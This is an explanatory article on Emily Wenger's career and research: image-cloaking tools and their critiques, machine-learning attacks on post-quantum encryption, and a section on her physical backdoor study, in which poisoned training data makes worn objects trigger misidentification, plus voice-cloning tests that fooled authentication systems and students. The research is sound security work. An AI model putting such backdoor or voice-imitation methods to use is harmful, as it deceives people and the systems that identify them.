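# Emily Wenger: career and research from the University of Chicago to Duke

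## Who is Emily Wenger, and how did she reach Duke?

Emily Wenger is a computer scientist who studies the security and privacy of artificial intelligence (AI). She is an assistant professor at Duke University in Durham, North Carolina, where she runs a research group called the Argus Lab. She builds tools for people who do not want others to train AI models on their photographs or artwork. She also trains AI models to look for weaknesses in new kinds of encryption. Before Duke, she worked as a mathematician for the US Department of Defense, earned a doctorate at the University of Chicago, and did research at Meta, which owns Facebook.

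Duke University's electrical and computer engineering faculty page, *Emily Wenger*, lists her as Cue Family Assistant Professor, Assistant Professor of Electrical and Computer Engineering, and Assistant Professor of Computer Science. "Cue Family" is the name of a professorship. Danfeng Zhang, listed in Duke University's *Ten Faculty Awarded Named Professorships*, also holds a Cue Family post. Wenger was still at Duke in November 2026, when she and Richard So, a professor of digital humanities, were leading a student team on how AI is changing music, art and writing, according to Duke Today's *What Happens to Human Creativity in the Age of AI* (2026).

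### Training data and machine-learning security

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of from rules written by a programmer. A face-recognition model learns from photographs labelled with names, and an image generator learns from pictures with captions. Developers of large models need a great deal of training data, and they often collect it from public websites without asking the people who made it or who appear in it.

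In her doctoral dissertation, *Reclaiming Data Agency in the Age of Ubiquitous Machine Learning*, Wenger (2023) set out the harms that can follow when developers train models on people's data. Using the data may itself violate someone's privacy. It may also enrol the person in a system they never chose. For example, once a developer has trained a face-recognition model on photographs of someone, the model's operator can identify that person in a picture taken by a stranger. Generative models, which produce new text or images, can also memorise pieces of their training data and reproduce them later.

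Other researchers had worked on these problems, but mostly from the developer's side. Some assumed that developers mean well and have consent. Others treated the use of the data as inevitable and tried to limit the damage. Wenger objected that developers often take data without consent, and that the people whose data they use do not trust them. A privacy technique that only the developer can apply protects no one if the developer chooses not to use it. She therefore argued for "data agency", a person's ability to know and control whether and how others use their data in machine learning, as a complement to existing methods.

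In their encryption research, Wenger and her collaborators use machine-learning models as tools for attack. Encryption should make a message look like noise to anyone without the key. Machine-learning models are good at finding regularities that people miss, so the researchers test whether a model can find enough of a pattern in that noise to reveal the secret. They target post-quantum cryptography, encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. If an ordinary computer running a machine-learning model could break one of these methods, the method would offer little protection even if it resisted quantum attacks.

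All of this falls within what researchers usually call machine-learning security, a field that also includes attacks on the models themselves. Wenger wrote several papers on such attacks as a student.

### From mathematics to security

Wenger graduated from Wheaton College, in Illinois, in 2016 with a double major in mathematics and physics, according to Siebel Scholars' *Emily Wenger*. She then spent two years as a mathematician at the Department of Defense and began her doctorate in 2018, according to AI and Faith's *Emily Wenger*.

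Little about the government job is public. The most informative account is an entry in the University of Chicago's *Neubauer Fellows*. It is under a different surname but is almost certainly hers, because the college, degree, graduation year, employer and doctoral adviser all match. The entry describes several years of applied research mathematics that touched on quantum computing, machine learning and blockchain (the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies). She planned to continue with machine learning and blockchain at Chicago, and hoped to lead research in government, a company or a university afterwards. She kept working on machine learning but seems to have dropped blockchain early, since it appears in none of the titles on Duke's list of her publications.

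Wenger explained the move in *Emily Wenger* (2023), the article in which Duke University's engineering school introduced her. She said she went to college to study mathematics and discovered while working in the US intelligence community that many problems there and in cybersecurity "require interesting work in math". This led to her two research interests. The speed of AI's progress then convinced her that security and privacy research had a lot of catching up to do.

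The explanation fits the encryption research better than the privacy tools. Codebreaking is mathematical and has long interested intelligence agencies, whereas the privacy tools are designed to help individuals protect their photographs from data collectors. Yet she published the privacy work first, in 2020, and her first paper on attacking encryption in 2022. That order probably reflects the influence of her doctoral laboratory.

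### Doctoral study at Chicago

That laboratory was the SAND Lab, which Wenger's advisers, Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, direct together. The computer science department at the University of Chicago expands the name as "Security, Algorithms, Networking and Data", while the university's *Heather Zheng* has "Systems" in place of "Security". The lab's subjects include security, machine learning, networked systems, data mining and the way people interact with computers.

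The lab had only recently come to the university when Wenger arrived. Zheng, an electrical engineer by training, had spent six years at Bell Labs and Microsoft Research Asia and twelve at the University of California, Santa Barbara, before moving to Chicago in 2017. Zhao had also been a professor at Santa Barbara, according to CASE's biographical note *Ben Y. Zhao*. The lab's reputation in 2018 therefore rested on its two leaders' earlier work elsewhere, which seems to have been mainly on networks and large online systems. Its best-known honours, including the Internet Defense Prize and a special mention in TIME magazine's list of best inventions, came in 2023 and later. By then it was known for protecting images against AI, partly through projects Wenger had worked on: Fawkes, which alters photographs to mislead face recognition, and Glaze, which protects artists' styles from imitation.

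Wenger received her master's degree in 2020 and her PhD in 2023. In an interview for the University of Chicago's *Alumni Spotlight*, from 2024 or shortly before, she named Zhao and Zheng as the strongest influence on her time there. Her favourite course was Computer Security, because it taught her methods she still used. She thought writing was the most useful skill she had learned, because she would need it in any job, including administrative ones. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted her doctorate, but she still found good problems and collaborators.

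Duke's list of Wenger's publications, which has twenty items from 2020 to March 2026, shows that the two sides of her research have largely separate origins. Zheng co-authored nine of the items, all from 2023 or earlier and all about the security of AI models or defending people against such models. Kristin Lauter, a mathematician who worked with Wenger at Meta, is named on another five, which concern attacks on encryption or the arithmetic underneath it. No paper on the list names both women.

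As a student, Wenger was also lead editor at AI and Faith, an organisation for religious people who think about AI. She explained in its *Featured Interview* that publicity for her research had brought her questions about ethics she did not yet feel equipped to answer.

### Fellowships and awards

Most of Wenger's awards are fellowships, which give graduate students money and some recognition of their promise. The University of Chicago awarded her the Neubauer fellowship, which it uses to recruit doctoral students in the humanities, social sciences and physical sciences. The university chooses fellows for their academic record and the promise it shows for future scholarship and teaching.

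GFSD is a nonprofit organisation whose name stands for Graduate Fellowships for STEM Diversity (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), though GFSD's *About* page has "Development" as the last word. Duke's 2023 article calls the fellowship the "Federal Graduate Fellowship for STEM Diversity", which makes it sound like a government award. The word "Federal" may come from the federal agencies and laboratories that take part in GFSD, along with companies and universities. The organisation dates from 1989 and was formerly the National Physical Science Consortium. It aims to increase the number of US citizens with graduate degrees in STEM subjects. GFSD offers each fellow $20,000 towards a stipend, typically for three to six years, and the chance of paid summer internships with an agency or company.

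The Mustard Seed Foundation, a Christian grant-maker, started the Harvey Fellowship in 1992 for Christian graduate students at leading universities who intend to bring their faith into fields where the foundation thinks Christians are scarce. Its *Harvey Fellows Overview* lists scientific research among those fields. Wenger was one of nine fellows in the 2021 group, the last that the foundation chose before the 28twelve Foundation took over the selection. The award carried a stipend of $16,000, renewable for up to two more years, according to Mustard Seed's *Harvey Fellows Program*.

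Wenger received three further distinctions near the end of her doctorate. One was the William Rainey Harper Dissertation Fellowship, which paid her a stipend for the academic year 2022–23 so that she could finish. University of Chicago's *UChicago CS Students Emily Wenger and Xu Zhang Receive Harper Fellowships* describes it as the highest honour for the university's graduate students. University of Chicago's *PSD recognizes four students with a William Rainey Harper Dissertation Fellowship* (2026) more modestly calls it "one of the University of Chicago's highest honors". Nine students in the Physical Sciences Division received the fellowship for 2022–23, compared with four for 2026–27.

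The Thomas and Stacey Siebel Foundation awards the Siebel Scholarship to students at sixteen universities in the United States and abroad. It wants to bring together people from business, science and engineering who will influence technology and policy. Siebel Scholars (2022) announced Wenger's selection that September. According to the University of Chicago's *Five UChicago CS Students Named to Siebel Scholars 2023 Class*, the foundation chose 83 students, five of them from Chicago's computer science department.

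In her final year, Wenger was selected for Rising Stars, a workshop that prepares early-career researchers in electrical engineering and computer science for the academic job market. A different university hosts it each time. In her statement for the programme, in UT Austin's *Emily Wenger*, she presented data agency as her main subject and put the wider threats from large machine-learning systems second. She did not mention encryption there, although she had already interned at Meta.

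She has also won awards for finished work. USENIX, an association that runs major conferences on computer systems and security, gave her its Internet Defense Prize and a Distinguished Paper Award. Forbes then put her on its "30 Under 30" list for 2024, together with Shawn Shan and Jenna Cryan, for their work on Glaze. The Daily Herald's *3 University of Chicago students make Forbes' '30 Under 30' list* reports more than 11,000 nominations. A magazine's list is a better measure of public interest than of scientific weight, and Wenger's own explanation also pointed to public interest. She told the University of Chicago that Glaze had "struck a chord with a lot of people".

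### The year between the doctorate and Duke

Duke published its article about Wenger on 24 July 2023, the month after the date on her dissertation, but said she would join the faculty on 1 July 2024. She spent most or all of the year in between at Meta. In the Alumni Spotlight interview, she gave her employer as "Meta (but soon Duke University)" and her job as research scientist. At FAIR, a Meta research group, she worked on machine-learning attacks against post-quantum encryption, a problem she had started on as a Meta intern during her doctorate.

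Wenger's entry in Duke University's directory of scholars lists her as Visiting Assistant Professor in the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering for 2023–2024, which overlaps with her job at Meta. Neither Duke nor Wenger has explained the overlap. The visiting title was probably a formal affiliation and not a second full-time post, since she named Meta as her employer and spoke of the Duke professorship as still to come.

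She said in the same interview that she had long wanted to be a professor, although she enjoyed the freedom Meta gave her to follow her own ideas. She chose Duke partly because she found the engineering school collegial when she visited, and partly because of the people already there. She hoped to work with Neil Gong, who, like her, combines machine learning with privacy research, and with Helen Li and Yiran Chen, who direct several large federally funded AI centres. Her teaching at Duke has been mostly supervisory. Six of the seven courses on her faculty page are independent studies, individual projects or special readings, and the seventh is an advanced-topics course in electrical and computer engineering.

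## What did she work on as a doctoral student in Chicago?

Wenger's main subject at Chicago was data agency. She wanted people to be able to act before a developer had their data, or at least to find out what had happened to it. The privacy methods she wanted to complement mostly apply after that point. Differential privacy, for example, is a training method that limits how much the finished model reveals about any one person, but the model is still trained on that person's data.

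Wenger described this in her Rising Stars statement as helping individuals "disrupt or discover" the use of their data. Her dissertation has a chapter on each approach. The chapter on disruption presents Fawkes, the tool for altering photographs, and the one on discovery proposes "data isotopes", marks that people add to their data so they can later test whether a model was trained on it. Another chapter covers direct attacks on a model.

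Her advisers, Zheng and Zhao, co-wrote all of her main Chicago papers. Shawn Shan, a fellow student, was first author of Fawkes and Glaze.

### Fawkes

In 2020 the New York Times reported that the company Clearview AI had collected more than three billion online photos and built a face-recognition system from them, without telling the people in the pictures. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) offered a defence that people could apply to their own photos before posting them. Shan and Wenger, who were equal first authors, published the paper with their colleagues at the USENIX Security conference.

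A face-recognition system uses a neural network called a feature extractor to turn each photo of a face into a list of numbers. Photos of the same person should produce similar lists, and photos of different people should produce very different ones. Fawkes alters a photo in ways that are very hard for a person to see but that change its list of numbers a lot. The researchers called this "cloaking".

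Suppose that Alice wants to protect her photos. Fawkes looks through a sample of people in a public collection of faces and picks someone whose numbers are very unlike hers. It then pairs each of Alice's photos with a photo of that person, the target, and solves this problem:

minimise Dist(Φ(t), Φ(x + δ)) over δ, subject to |δ| < ρ

Here x is Alice's photo, t is the target's photo, and δ is the change Fawkes makes to Alice's photo. Φ is the feature extractor, and Dist is the distance between two lists of numbers. |δ| measures how visible the change is, and ρ is the limit on that visibility. Fawkes searches for the change that brings Alice's numbers as close as possible to the target's without noticeably altering her photo.

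A company that trains a recogniser on the cloaked photos will attach Alice's name to numbers near the target's. When a street camera later photographs her real face, its numbers are far from those stored under her name, so the recogniser picks someone else. The target does not need to be in the company's database, but the database must contain enough other people for Alice to be mistaken for one of them. In one test, cloaking succeeded 68% of the time when the database contained only two people, and more than 99% of the time when it contained more than six.

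Shan and colleagues measured protection as the share of a person's unaltered photos that the recogniser misidentified. On collections of celebrity photos, protection was 100% when Fawkes and the recogniser used the same feature extractor. Cloaks worked less well when the extractors differed, so the researchers retrained Fawkes's extractor to be less sensitive to small changes. Cloaks made with this "robust" extractor gave at least 95% protection against recognisers built on other extractors and 100% against models that the researchers trained from scratch.

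The team also tested three commercial services with 82 photos of one author, using 50 to train each service and 32 to test it. Robust cloaks gave 100% protection against all three. Ordinary cloaks gave 100% against Microsoft's service, 34% against Amazon's and 0% against Face++, a Chinese system. In this test of one person's face, protection depended heavily on matching the cloak to the recogniser.

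Protection also depended on keeping uncloaked photos off the internet. It fell below 39% when more than 15% of the photos the recogniser trained on were uncloaked. The researchers suggested that Alice open a second account and fill it with pictures of someone else, altered so that their numbers resembled those of her real face. This kept protection above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of her photos were uncloaked. Running a second account is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to share photos, and the test assumed that she knew which feature extractor the company used.

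### The main objection to cloaking

Shan and colleagues admitted that Fawkes was not "future-proof", but they expected cloaking to improve as recognisers did. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argued that this would not help. Once a company has copied a user's photo, the user cannot change the cloak on that copy, and the company can train a better recogniser on it years later. A new version of Fawkes would protect only new photos, which the company could ignore. Faces change slowly enough that a model trained on pictures of a 20-year-old can recognise the same person at 30. A cloak therefore has to work against every recogniser built during those years, and the developers of those recognisers only have to overcome cloaks that already exist.

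They tested this on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities, with 20 different people taking the part of the Fawkes user. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one recogniser, the one its developers had designed it against. Version 1.0, from April 2021, caused a 100% error rate in the recogniser it targeted and also worked against several other established ones, but it failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. When the researchers trained a recogniser with knowledge of the cloaking tools, it made no more mistakes on people who used them than on anyone else.

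Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021, according to Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, and people who had used the original version could not recover their privacy by switching to the new one, version 1.0. When half of a person's photos had the old cloak and half the new, a recogniser that version 1.0 had completely defeated made errors only 6% of the time. A single photo without a cloak could also greatly reduce protection. The researchers also built a detector that identified cloaked photos almost perfectly, and they warned that the police might take an interest in people who used cloaks. Their greatest concern was that people would trust the tool and post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

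The tests somewhat favoured the recognisers. The photos came from a tidy research collection, and most tests matched each face to the most similar photo on file, a method that Shan and colleagues had not designed Fawkes to defeat. But the argument about timing applies to any kind of recogniser. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that people needed laws restricting face recognition.

Wenger soon accepted much of this. *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021) surveys tools that people can use against face recognition. She was first author, and the paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. It divides face recognition into five stages: collecting images, preparing them, training a feature extractor, building a database of known faces, and matching a new face against that database. Fawkes interferes with the database. Other tools, such as patterned T-shirts that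 stop software from detecting a person at all, interfere at other stages.

The team then asked whether each kind of tool:

- keeps working as face recognition improves
- protects people who already have ordinary photos online
- works without help from anyone else
- is easy to use
- avoids harming other people.

No existing tool met the first condition. Wenger and colleagues also noted evidence that a company that keeps adapting may always defeat tools like Fawkes eventually. They pointed out that making a system mistake Alice for someone else could harm that person. They thought websites were better placed than individuals to protect photos, partly because a website can also protect pictures of Alice that her friends post. Websites can also limit automated copying, a subject Wenger returned to at Duke.

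### Glaze

In September 2022 artists contacted the Chicago researchers about image generators that imitated their work. Someone can copy an artist's style by further training a general image generator on as few as 20 of the artist's pictures, which takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), presented at USENIX Security, adapted cloaking to prevent this copying. Wenger was third of the six authors, so her part was probably smaller than in Fawkes.

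Fawkes performed poorly against image generators. A face recogniser extracts numbers that mainly represent identity, but an image generator's numbers also represent objects, colours and positions. Fawkes could change an image only slightly, and much of that change went into these other features. Glaze first makes a copy of the artwork in another style, such as a Van Gogh oil painting. It then alters the original to bring its numbers closer to the copy's. Because both versions show the same scene, the alteration mostly affects style, and a generator that trains on the altered artwork learns the wrong style.

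The researchers asked artists to judge the results because style is hard to measure automatically. With Glaze, artists rated the protection successful 93.3% of the time, compared with 4.6% when the imitator had unaltered pictures. The rate fell to 87.2% when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked. More than 92% of the 1,156 artists in the main survey were willing to post pictures with the standard level of alteration. The team released Glaze for free in March 2023 and counted more than 740,000 downloads by June.

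In the paper, Shan and colleagues also replied to the criticism of Fawkes. They tried the robust training method of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues against Glaze, and artists still rated the protection successful more than 88.7% of the time. The team explained that a weakened cloak often fails to change the name that a face recogniser outputs, but an image generator's output changes with every small shift in style, and even a slightly wrong style can spoil an imitation. This is a reasonable answer to one method, but it does not address methods that someone might invent later. The team again said they were "under no illusion" about long-term protection, and hoped Glaze would help artists until laws caught up.

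Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that protection could fail much sooner. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had also worked on the criticism of Fawkes. The team tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists, and concluded that people with little skill could bypass all three with existing software. Even when the researchers used a standard training program and did not try to defeat Glaze, it protected pictures much less well than its developers had reported.

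The two teams also used different judges. Hönig and colleagues used paid online workers because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the tools' limits. They argued that ordinary people's opinions matter because these people may buy art. Shan and colleagues had asked artists, who may notice flaws that customers miss.

Hönig and colleagues told the Glaze developers about their findings before publication, and the developers released version 2.1, which protects against the specific attacks in the study. Artists can use it on new work and on pictures they repost, but it cannot change copies others have already downloaded.

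A different team, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), then went further with *LightShed*, a system that detects and removes protective alterations. It detected pictures protected by Nightshade, another tool for artists, with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge. That figure does not cover Glaze, but the researchers concluded that both tools offer "only a false sense of protection" (TU Darmstadt, *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25*, 2025). Together, Glaze and Nightshade had more than 8.8 million downloads, according to the LightShed project page. Hanna Foerster, the first author, told the University of Cambridge that she hoped the work would lead to stronger protection designed around artists.

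*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) repeats the point that a defender has only one chance to protect an image. A cloak may still hinder someone whose model is vulnerable to it. But the person who posts the picture can't know which model someone will use, so cloaking doesn't make it safe to publish something they would otherwise keep private.

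### Physical backdoors

Wenger's second line of research at Chicago was on the threats that machine-learning systems pose or face. As first author of *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), she worked with Passanati and other colleagues to study backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model works normally until its input contains a chosen trigger. Earlier researchers had mostly used digital patterns as triggers, which an attacker has to insert into an image after it is taken. Wenger and her colleagues tested whether an object that someone wears would work instead. They presented the study in 2021 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference.

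Wenger and her colleagues took 3,205 photos of ten volunteers with and without seven objects: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took some of the photos of people wearing an object, labelled them all as one chosen person, and added them to a face recogniser's training data. They then checked whether the recogniser would identify anyone wearing the object as that person, and repeated the test with each volunteer as the chosen person.

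When these mislabelled photos made up a quarter of the training data, six of the seven objects worked at least 98% of the time on one widely used type of model, which still recognised at least 98% of ordinary photos correctly. Earrings worked only 69% of the time, because face recognisers rely mostly on the centre of the face. Results on two other types of model were similar, although white tape worked only 81% of the time on one. Four leading defences did not perform as expected. Their designers had assumed that a model's internal processing would differ between triggered and ordinary pictures, which was not true for physical objects.

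The attack required control of about 15–25% of the training data, which would be difficult for an outsider to achieve in a large system. The recogniser was also very small and identified only ten people. The study shows that everyday objects can work as triggers, but it gives little idea of how often anyone could carry out such an attack.

The team's study had presented backdoors as a danger, but Wenger listed it in her dissertation as a form of data agency. People put into a face-recognition system without their consent could use a backdoor to fight back. She regarded direct attack as a measure for extreme cases.

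### Synthetic voices

In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues tested whether imitations of a person's voice could deceive computers and people. Wenger was also first author of this study, which appeared at CCS, a computer-security conference. The team used two publicly available programs and less than five minutes of recorded speech from each person. The main results come from the program that was much more effective.

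The researchers imitated 90 speakers and played the imitations to two speaker-recognition systems, which check a person's identity by voice. Resemblyzer, an open-source system, accepted 50.5% of the imitations based on one collection of native English speakers and 100% of those based on another. Microsoft's Azure accepted 29.5% and 21.5%, respectively. But it accepted at least one of ten attempts for 62.5% of these speakers, so an attacker who could keep trying would often succeed. Imitations of women and of native English speakers worked better on both systems overall. Background noise in the original recordings reduced the success rate to zero.

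Fourteen volunteers then tested imitations of their voices on their own accounts. Nine got into WeChat, a messaging and payment app, though for most of them only one or two of the six samples worked consistently. Amazon's Alexa responded to 62.2% of the imitated commands as it would to the real speaker, including requests to check email and make a donation.

People were harder to fool when they were listening carefully. In an online survey, 200 people compared real voices with imitations of them. They correctly said the two were different speakers about half the time when the voice was a stranger's, and 80% of the time when it was Donald Trump's or Michelle Obama's. Telling them that some of the speech might be fake made them more suspicious.

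The team also interviewed 14 computer-science graduate students over Zoom, with the cameras off. One interviewer spoke normally, while the second played imitations of their own voice. All 14 students answered the fake voice's questions, opened a website when asked, and gave their student ID numbers. The researchers had told ten of them that the second interviewer was ill, and several said afterwards that this excuse had removed any doubts. Others had trusted the real interviewer or had thought it rude to comment on someone's voice. The students had good reason to trust people from their own department, so the result reflects the familiar setting as much as the quality of the imitation.

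The team also tested two defences, one meant to prevent imitation and the other to detect it, and both fell short. These figures are for free software from 2021. Even then, Wenger and her colleagues considered them a conservative measure of the threat, because companies had better systems trained on more data. The team expected the danger to grow as the technology improved.

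## What did she do at Meta AI, and can machine learning break new encryption?

At Meta, Wenger helped develop SALSA, a series of attacks that use machine learning to recover the secrets behind a new kind of encryption. The attacks have succeeded against weakened versions of it, but not against the version the US government has adopted as a standard. Cryptographers have also shown that conventional methods can do much of the same work with less computing.

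Her main collaborators were Kristin Lauter and François Charton, both then at Meta. Lauter had already published research on weak forms of the underlying mathematical problem. Charton studies how neural networks learn arithmetic, and an idea from Charton's other research later improved the attack.

### Post-quantum cryptography and Learning with Errors

Most encryption that protects online messages and payments depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the factors of a very large number. In 1994 Peter Shor published a method that would let a large quantum computer solve these problems quickly. Nobody has built a quantum computer powerful enough to do this, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a competition to find replacement encryption methods. It announced its first choices in 2022 and in 2024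 published a standard based on one of them, Kyber, which two computers can use to agree on an encryption key.

Kyber relies on a version of Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that Oded Regev introduced in 2005. An attacker sees many rows of random numbers, with a result for each row, and has to find a secret list of numbers. Each result combines its row with that same secret list, plus a small random error. The arithmetic is modular, meaning numbers wrap around at a fixed value, the modulus, as hours do on a clock.

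Suppose the modulus is 23, the secret is (1, 0, 1) and the first public row is (5, 9, 20). Multiplying each number in the row by the matching entry of the secret and adding the products gives 5 + 0 + 20 = 25, which is 2 modulo 23. Adding an error of 1 gives 3.

Without errors, the attacker could find the secret with school algebra. If a second row is (1, 4, 6), its correct result is 7. Multiplying the second equation by 5 and subtracting it from the first removes the first unknown and leaves 12s₂ + 13s₃ = 13 (modulo 23), where s₂ and s₃ are the second and third entries of the secret. One more row would normally be enough to find the whole secret. But if both results contain an error of 1, the attacker starts with 3 and 8, and the same steps give 9 instead of 13, an error of 4. With hundreds of unknowns, the errors soon grow so large that the attacker can learn nothing from the final equations.

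The toy secret contains only zeros and ones, so the attacker could try all eight possibilities. Real secrets are far too long for that, but designers sometimes restrict them to make calculations faster. A "small" secret contains only small numbers, such as 0 and 1 (a binary secret) or −1, 0 and 1 (a ternary secret). A "sparse" secret is mostly zeros. Sparse secrets are useful in homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. HEAAN, a homomorphic encryption program, uses secrets with 32,768 entries, only 64 of them nonzero. Kyber's secrets are small but not sparse. In its smallest standard setting, a secret has 512 entries between −3 and 3, of which about 350 are nonzero on average.

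### How SALSA works

Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked in *SALSA* whether a machine-learning model could find a secret despite the errors. Wenger and the University of Birmingham's Mingjie Chen contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference.

The researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to predict the result from the public row. All the training examples used the same secret, so a model that predicts better than chance must have learned something about it. The researchers then used two methods to extract the secret from the model's predictions.

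In the first method, the researchers gave the model a row of zeros with one large number in it. If the secret has a 0 in that position, the correct result is close to 0, and if it has a 1, the result is close to the large number. With the toy secret, the row (15, 0, 0) gives 15 and the row (0, 15, 0) gives 0, before any error is added. They repeated this for every position. In the second method, they took an ordinary row and changed one number at random. If the secret has a 0 in that position, the change doesn't affect the correct result, so the model's prediction should still be about right.

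They checked each guess by using it to recalculate the results. With a correct guess, the recalculated results differ from the originals only by the small errors, while a wrong guess gives differences spread over the whole range. Because they could check guesses easily, they did not need an accurate model. The second method could start once 30% of predictions differed from the correct result by less than a tenth of the modulus, compared with 20% for random guessing.

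SALSA recovered binary secrets with up to 128 entries, but only three of the entries were ones. There are only 341,376 such secrets with 128 entries, and a computer could quickly try them all. The attack took 46 hours and needed about five million results, whereas an attacker gets 768 from Kyber's smallest setting. Wenger and colleagues aimed to show that a transformer could attack LWE at all, and did not claim that their attack was faster than existing ones or could break real systems.

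They also suspected that wrapping limited the attack. Each extra 1 in the secret adds another number to the sum, so the sum wraps around more often, and wrapping is hard for transformers to learn. To test this, the researchers limited the size of the numbers in the public rows. For secrets of 50 entries, the attack then worked with up to 30% ones, instead of 8%. A real attacker cannot choose the public rows, but can combine them into new rows with smaller numbers.

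### Picante, Verde and Fresca

Li, Sotáková and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *SalsaPicante*. They used lattice reduction, a family of standard codebreaking algorithms that combine equations to make the numbers in them smaller, though this also makes the errors larger. Picante starts with only four results for each entry of the secret and applies lattice reduction to many random selections of these results to produce about four million training examples. Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, a later paper in the series, that Picante recovered binary secrets with 350 entries, 60 of them ones. The Picante team stated that the attack did not threaten NIST's proposed standards. Wenger said in 2023 that it had not broken any standardised algorithm but might one day.

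*SALSA VERDE*, by Li, Wenger and colleagues, extended the attack to ternary secrets and to secrets with a wider range of small numbers. With better lattice reduction and a better way of reading the secret from the model, the attack recovered secrets with 512 entries, 63 of them non-zero. Ternary secrets were no safer than binary ones. The team also explained theoretically why large sums that wrap around are difficult for the models.

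Samuel Stevens was first author of the next version, Fresca (2024), which reached secrets with 1,024 entries. Fresca represents each number as a point on a circle, so that 22 and 0, which are neighbours when the modulus is 23, are also close together in the model's input. This halved the length of that input. The secret's length alone overstates the progress, because LWE gets easier as the modulus grows, and Fresca's modulus at that size was about 2⁵⁰, compared with 3,329 in Kyber.

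### Comparisons with conventional attacks

In August 2023 three cryptographers, including Picante co-author Jana Sotáková, compared Verde with existing methods in *Salsa Verde versus the Actual State of the Art* (Ducas, Postlethwaite and Sotáková, 2023). They objected that the Salsa team had chosen unusual versions of LWE, with very sparse secrets and sometimes a large modulus. They concluded that even on these, Verde was "several orders of magnitude behind the state of the art". They timed conventional attacks on two of Verde's problems. These attacks used about 270 and 990 times less computing than Verde, with fewer than 100 lines of code. They had no timings for the other problems.

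Wenger then led a larger comparison, *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. Cryptographers usually estimate theoretically how much computation an attack needs, but the researchers ran four attacks against the same secrets on the same kind of machine. Their settings imitate Kyber and homomorphic encryption, but with sparse secrets. They made the problem harder by increasing the number of non-zero entries in the secrets, and tried ten secrets for each number.

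One of the four was SALSA, which they adapted to Kyber's wider range of secret entries. They varied one number in a row and measured how fast the model's prediction changed, since that rate should equal the secret entry. Another was the primal attack, a conventional method that turns LWE into a search for the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A third, the meet-in-the-middle attack, builds a large table of partial guesses. It detects whether the results come from a secret but does not recover it.

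The last, Cool and Cruel, came from Niklas Nolte, Wenger and others at Meta in 2024 and uses no machine learning. Lattice reduction leaves large numbers in some positions of each row and small ones in the rest. The attack first tries every possibility for the secret's entries in the "cruel" positions, where the numbers are large. The remaining "cool" entries are then easy to find.

The table gives the largest number of non-zero entries at which each attack succeeded at least once.

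| Setting | SALSA | Cool and Cruel | Meet-in-the-middle (detection only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber-like, 512 entries, modulus about 2¹² (as in Kyber) | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Kyber-like, 512 entries, modulus about 2²⁸ | 18 | 25 | 12 |
| Kyber-like, 768 entries, modulus about 2³⁵ | 16 | 19 | 14 |
| Homomorphic, 1,024 entries, modulus about 2²⁶ | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Homomorphic, 1,024 entries, modulus about 2²⁹ | 10 | 12 | 9 |
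| Homomorphic, 1,024 entries, modulus about 2⁵⁰ | 17 | 20 | 16 |

Cool and Cruel performed best in every setting, and in the first it used 161 processors to prepare its data, compared with SALSA's 3,216. The primal attack recovered no secrets in more than 1,100 hours. Attacks rarely succeeded on the hardest secrets they could recover. In the first setting, SALSA recovered one of the ten secrets with nine non-zero entries, and Cool and Cruel recovered two of the ten with eleven non-zero entries.

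Wenger and colleagues also found that SALSA never recovered a secret with more than three non-zero entries in the cruel positions. With three or fewer, most sums wrap around no more than once, so the model hardly has to learn modular arithmetic. A weak random-number routine was also a practical danger. When they generated the public rows with one from the C programming language, SALSA recovered secrets with 90 non-zero entries out of 256.

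Other cryptographers disputed the poor result for the primal attack. *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE* (Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues, 2026), presented at the Eurocrypt conference, argued that the benchmark had tested the wrong version of the attack. Since most entries of a sparse secret are zero, an attacker can guess a set of positions that contain only zeros, delete them and solve the smaller problem that remains. If the guess is wrong, the attacker tries another set. The benchmark had left this version out, although hybrid forms of the primal attack were on its list of attacks to add. Karenin and colleagues also showed that Cool and Cruel was a form of an attack Martin Albrecht had published in 2017.

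They then tried a related version of the primal attack on the benchmark's own problems. In the first setting, with eleven non-zero entries, it succeeded in five of six attempts, each within six hours, on one server with a single graphics processor. Cool and Cruel had needed at least 28 hours and 256 older graphics processors. The new attack also recovered secrets with twelve non-zero entries. Some of this advantage came from newer hardware and much faster lattice-reduction software, which could also help the other attacks. Results on smaller problems were more mixed, and in a talk on *Cool + Cruel = Dual*, Kirshanova described a conventional attack more modestly as "on par in terms of time" and needing fewer results. Even so, SALSA had lost to Cool and Cruel in every setting, so the benchmark gives no reason to prefer machine learning.

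### Newer machine-learning attacks

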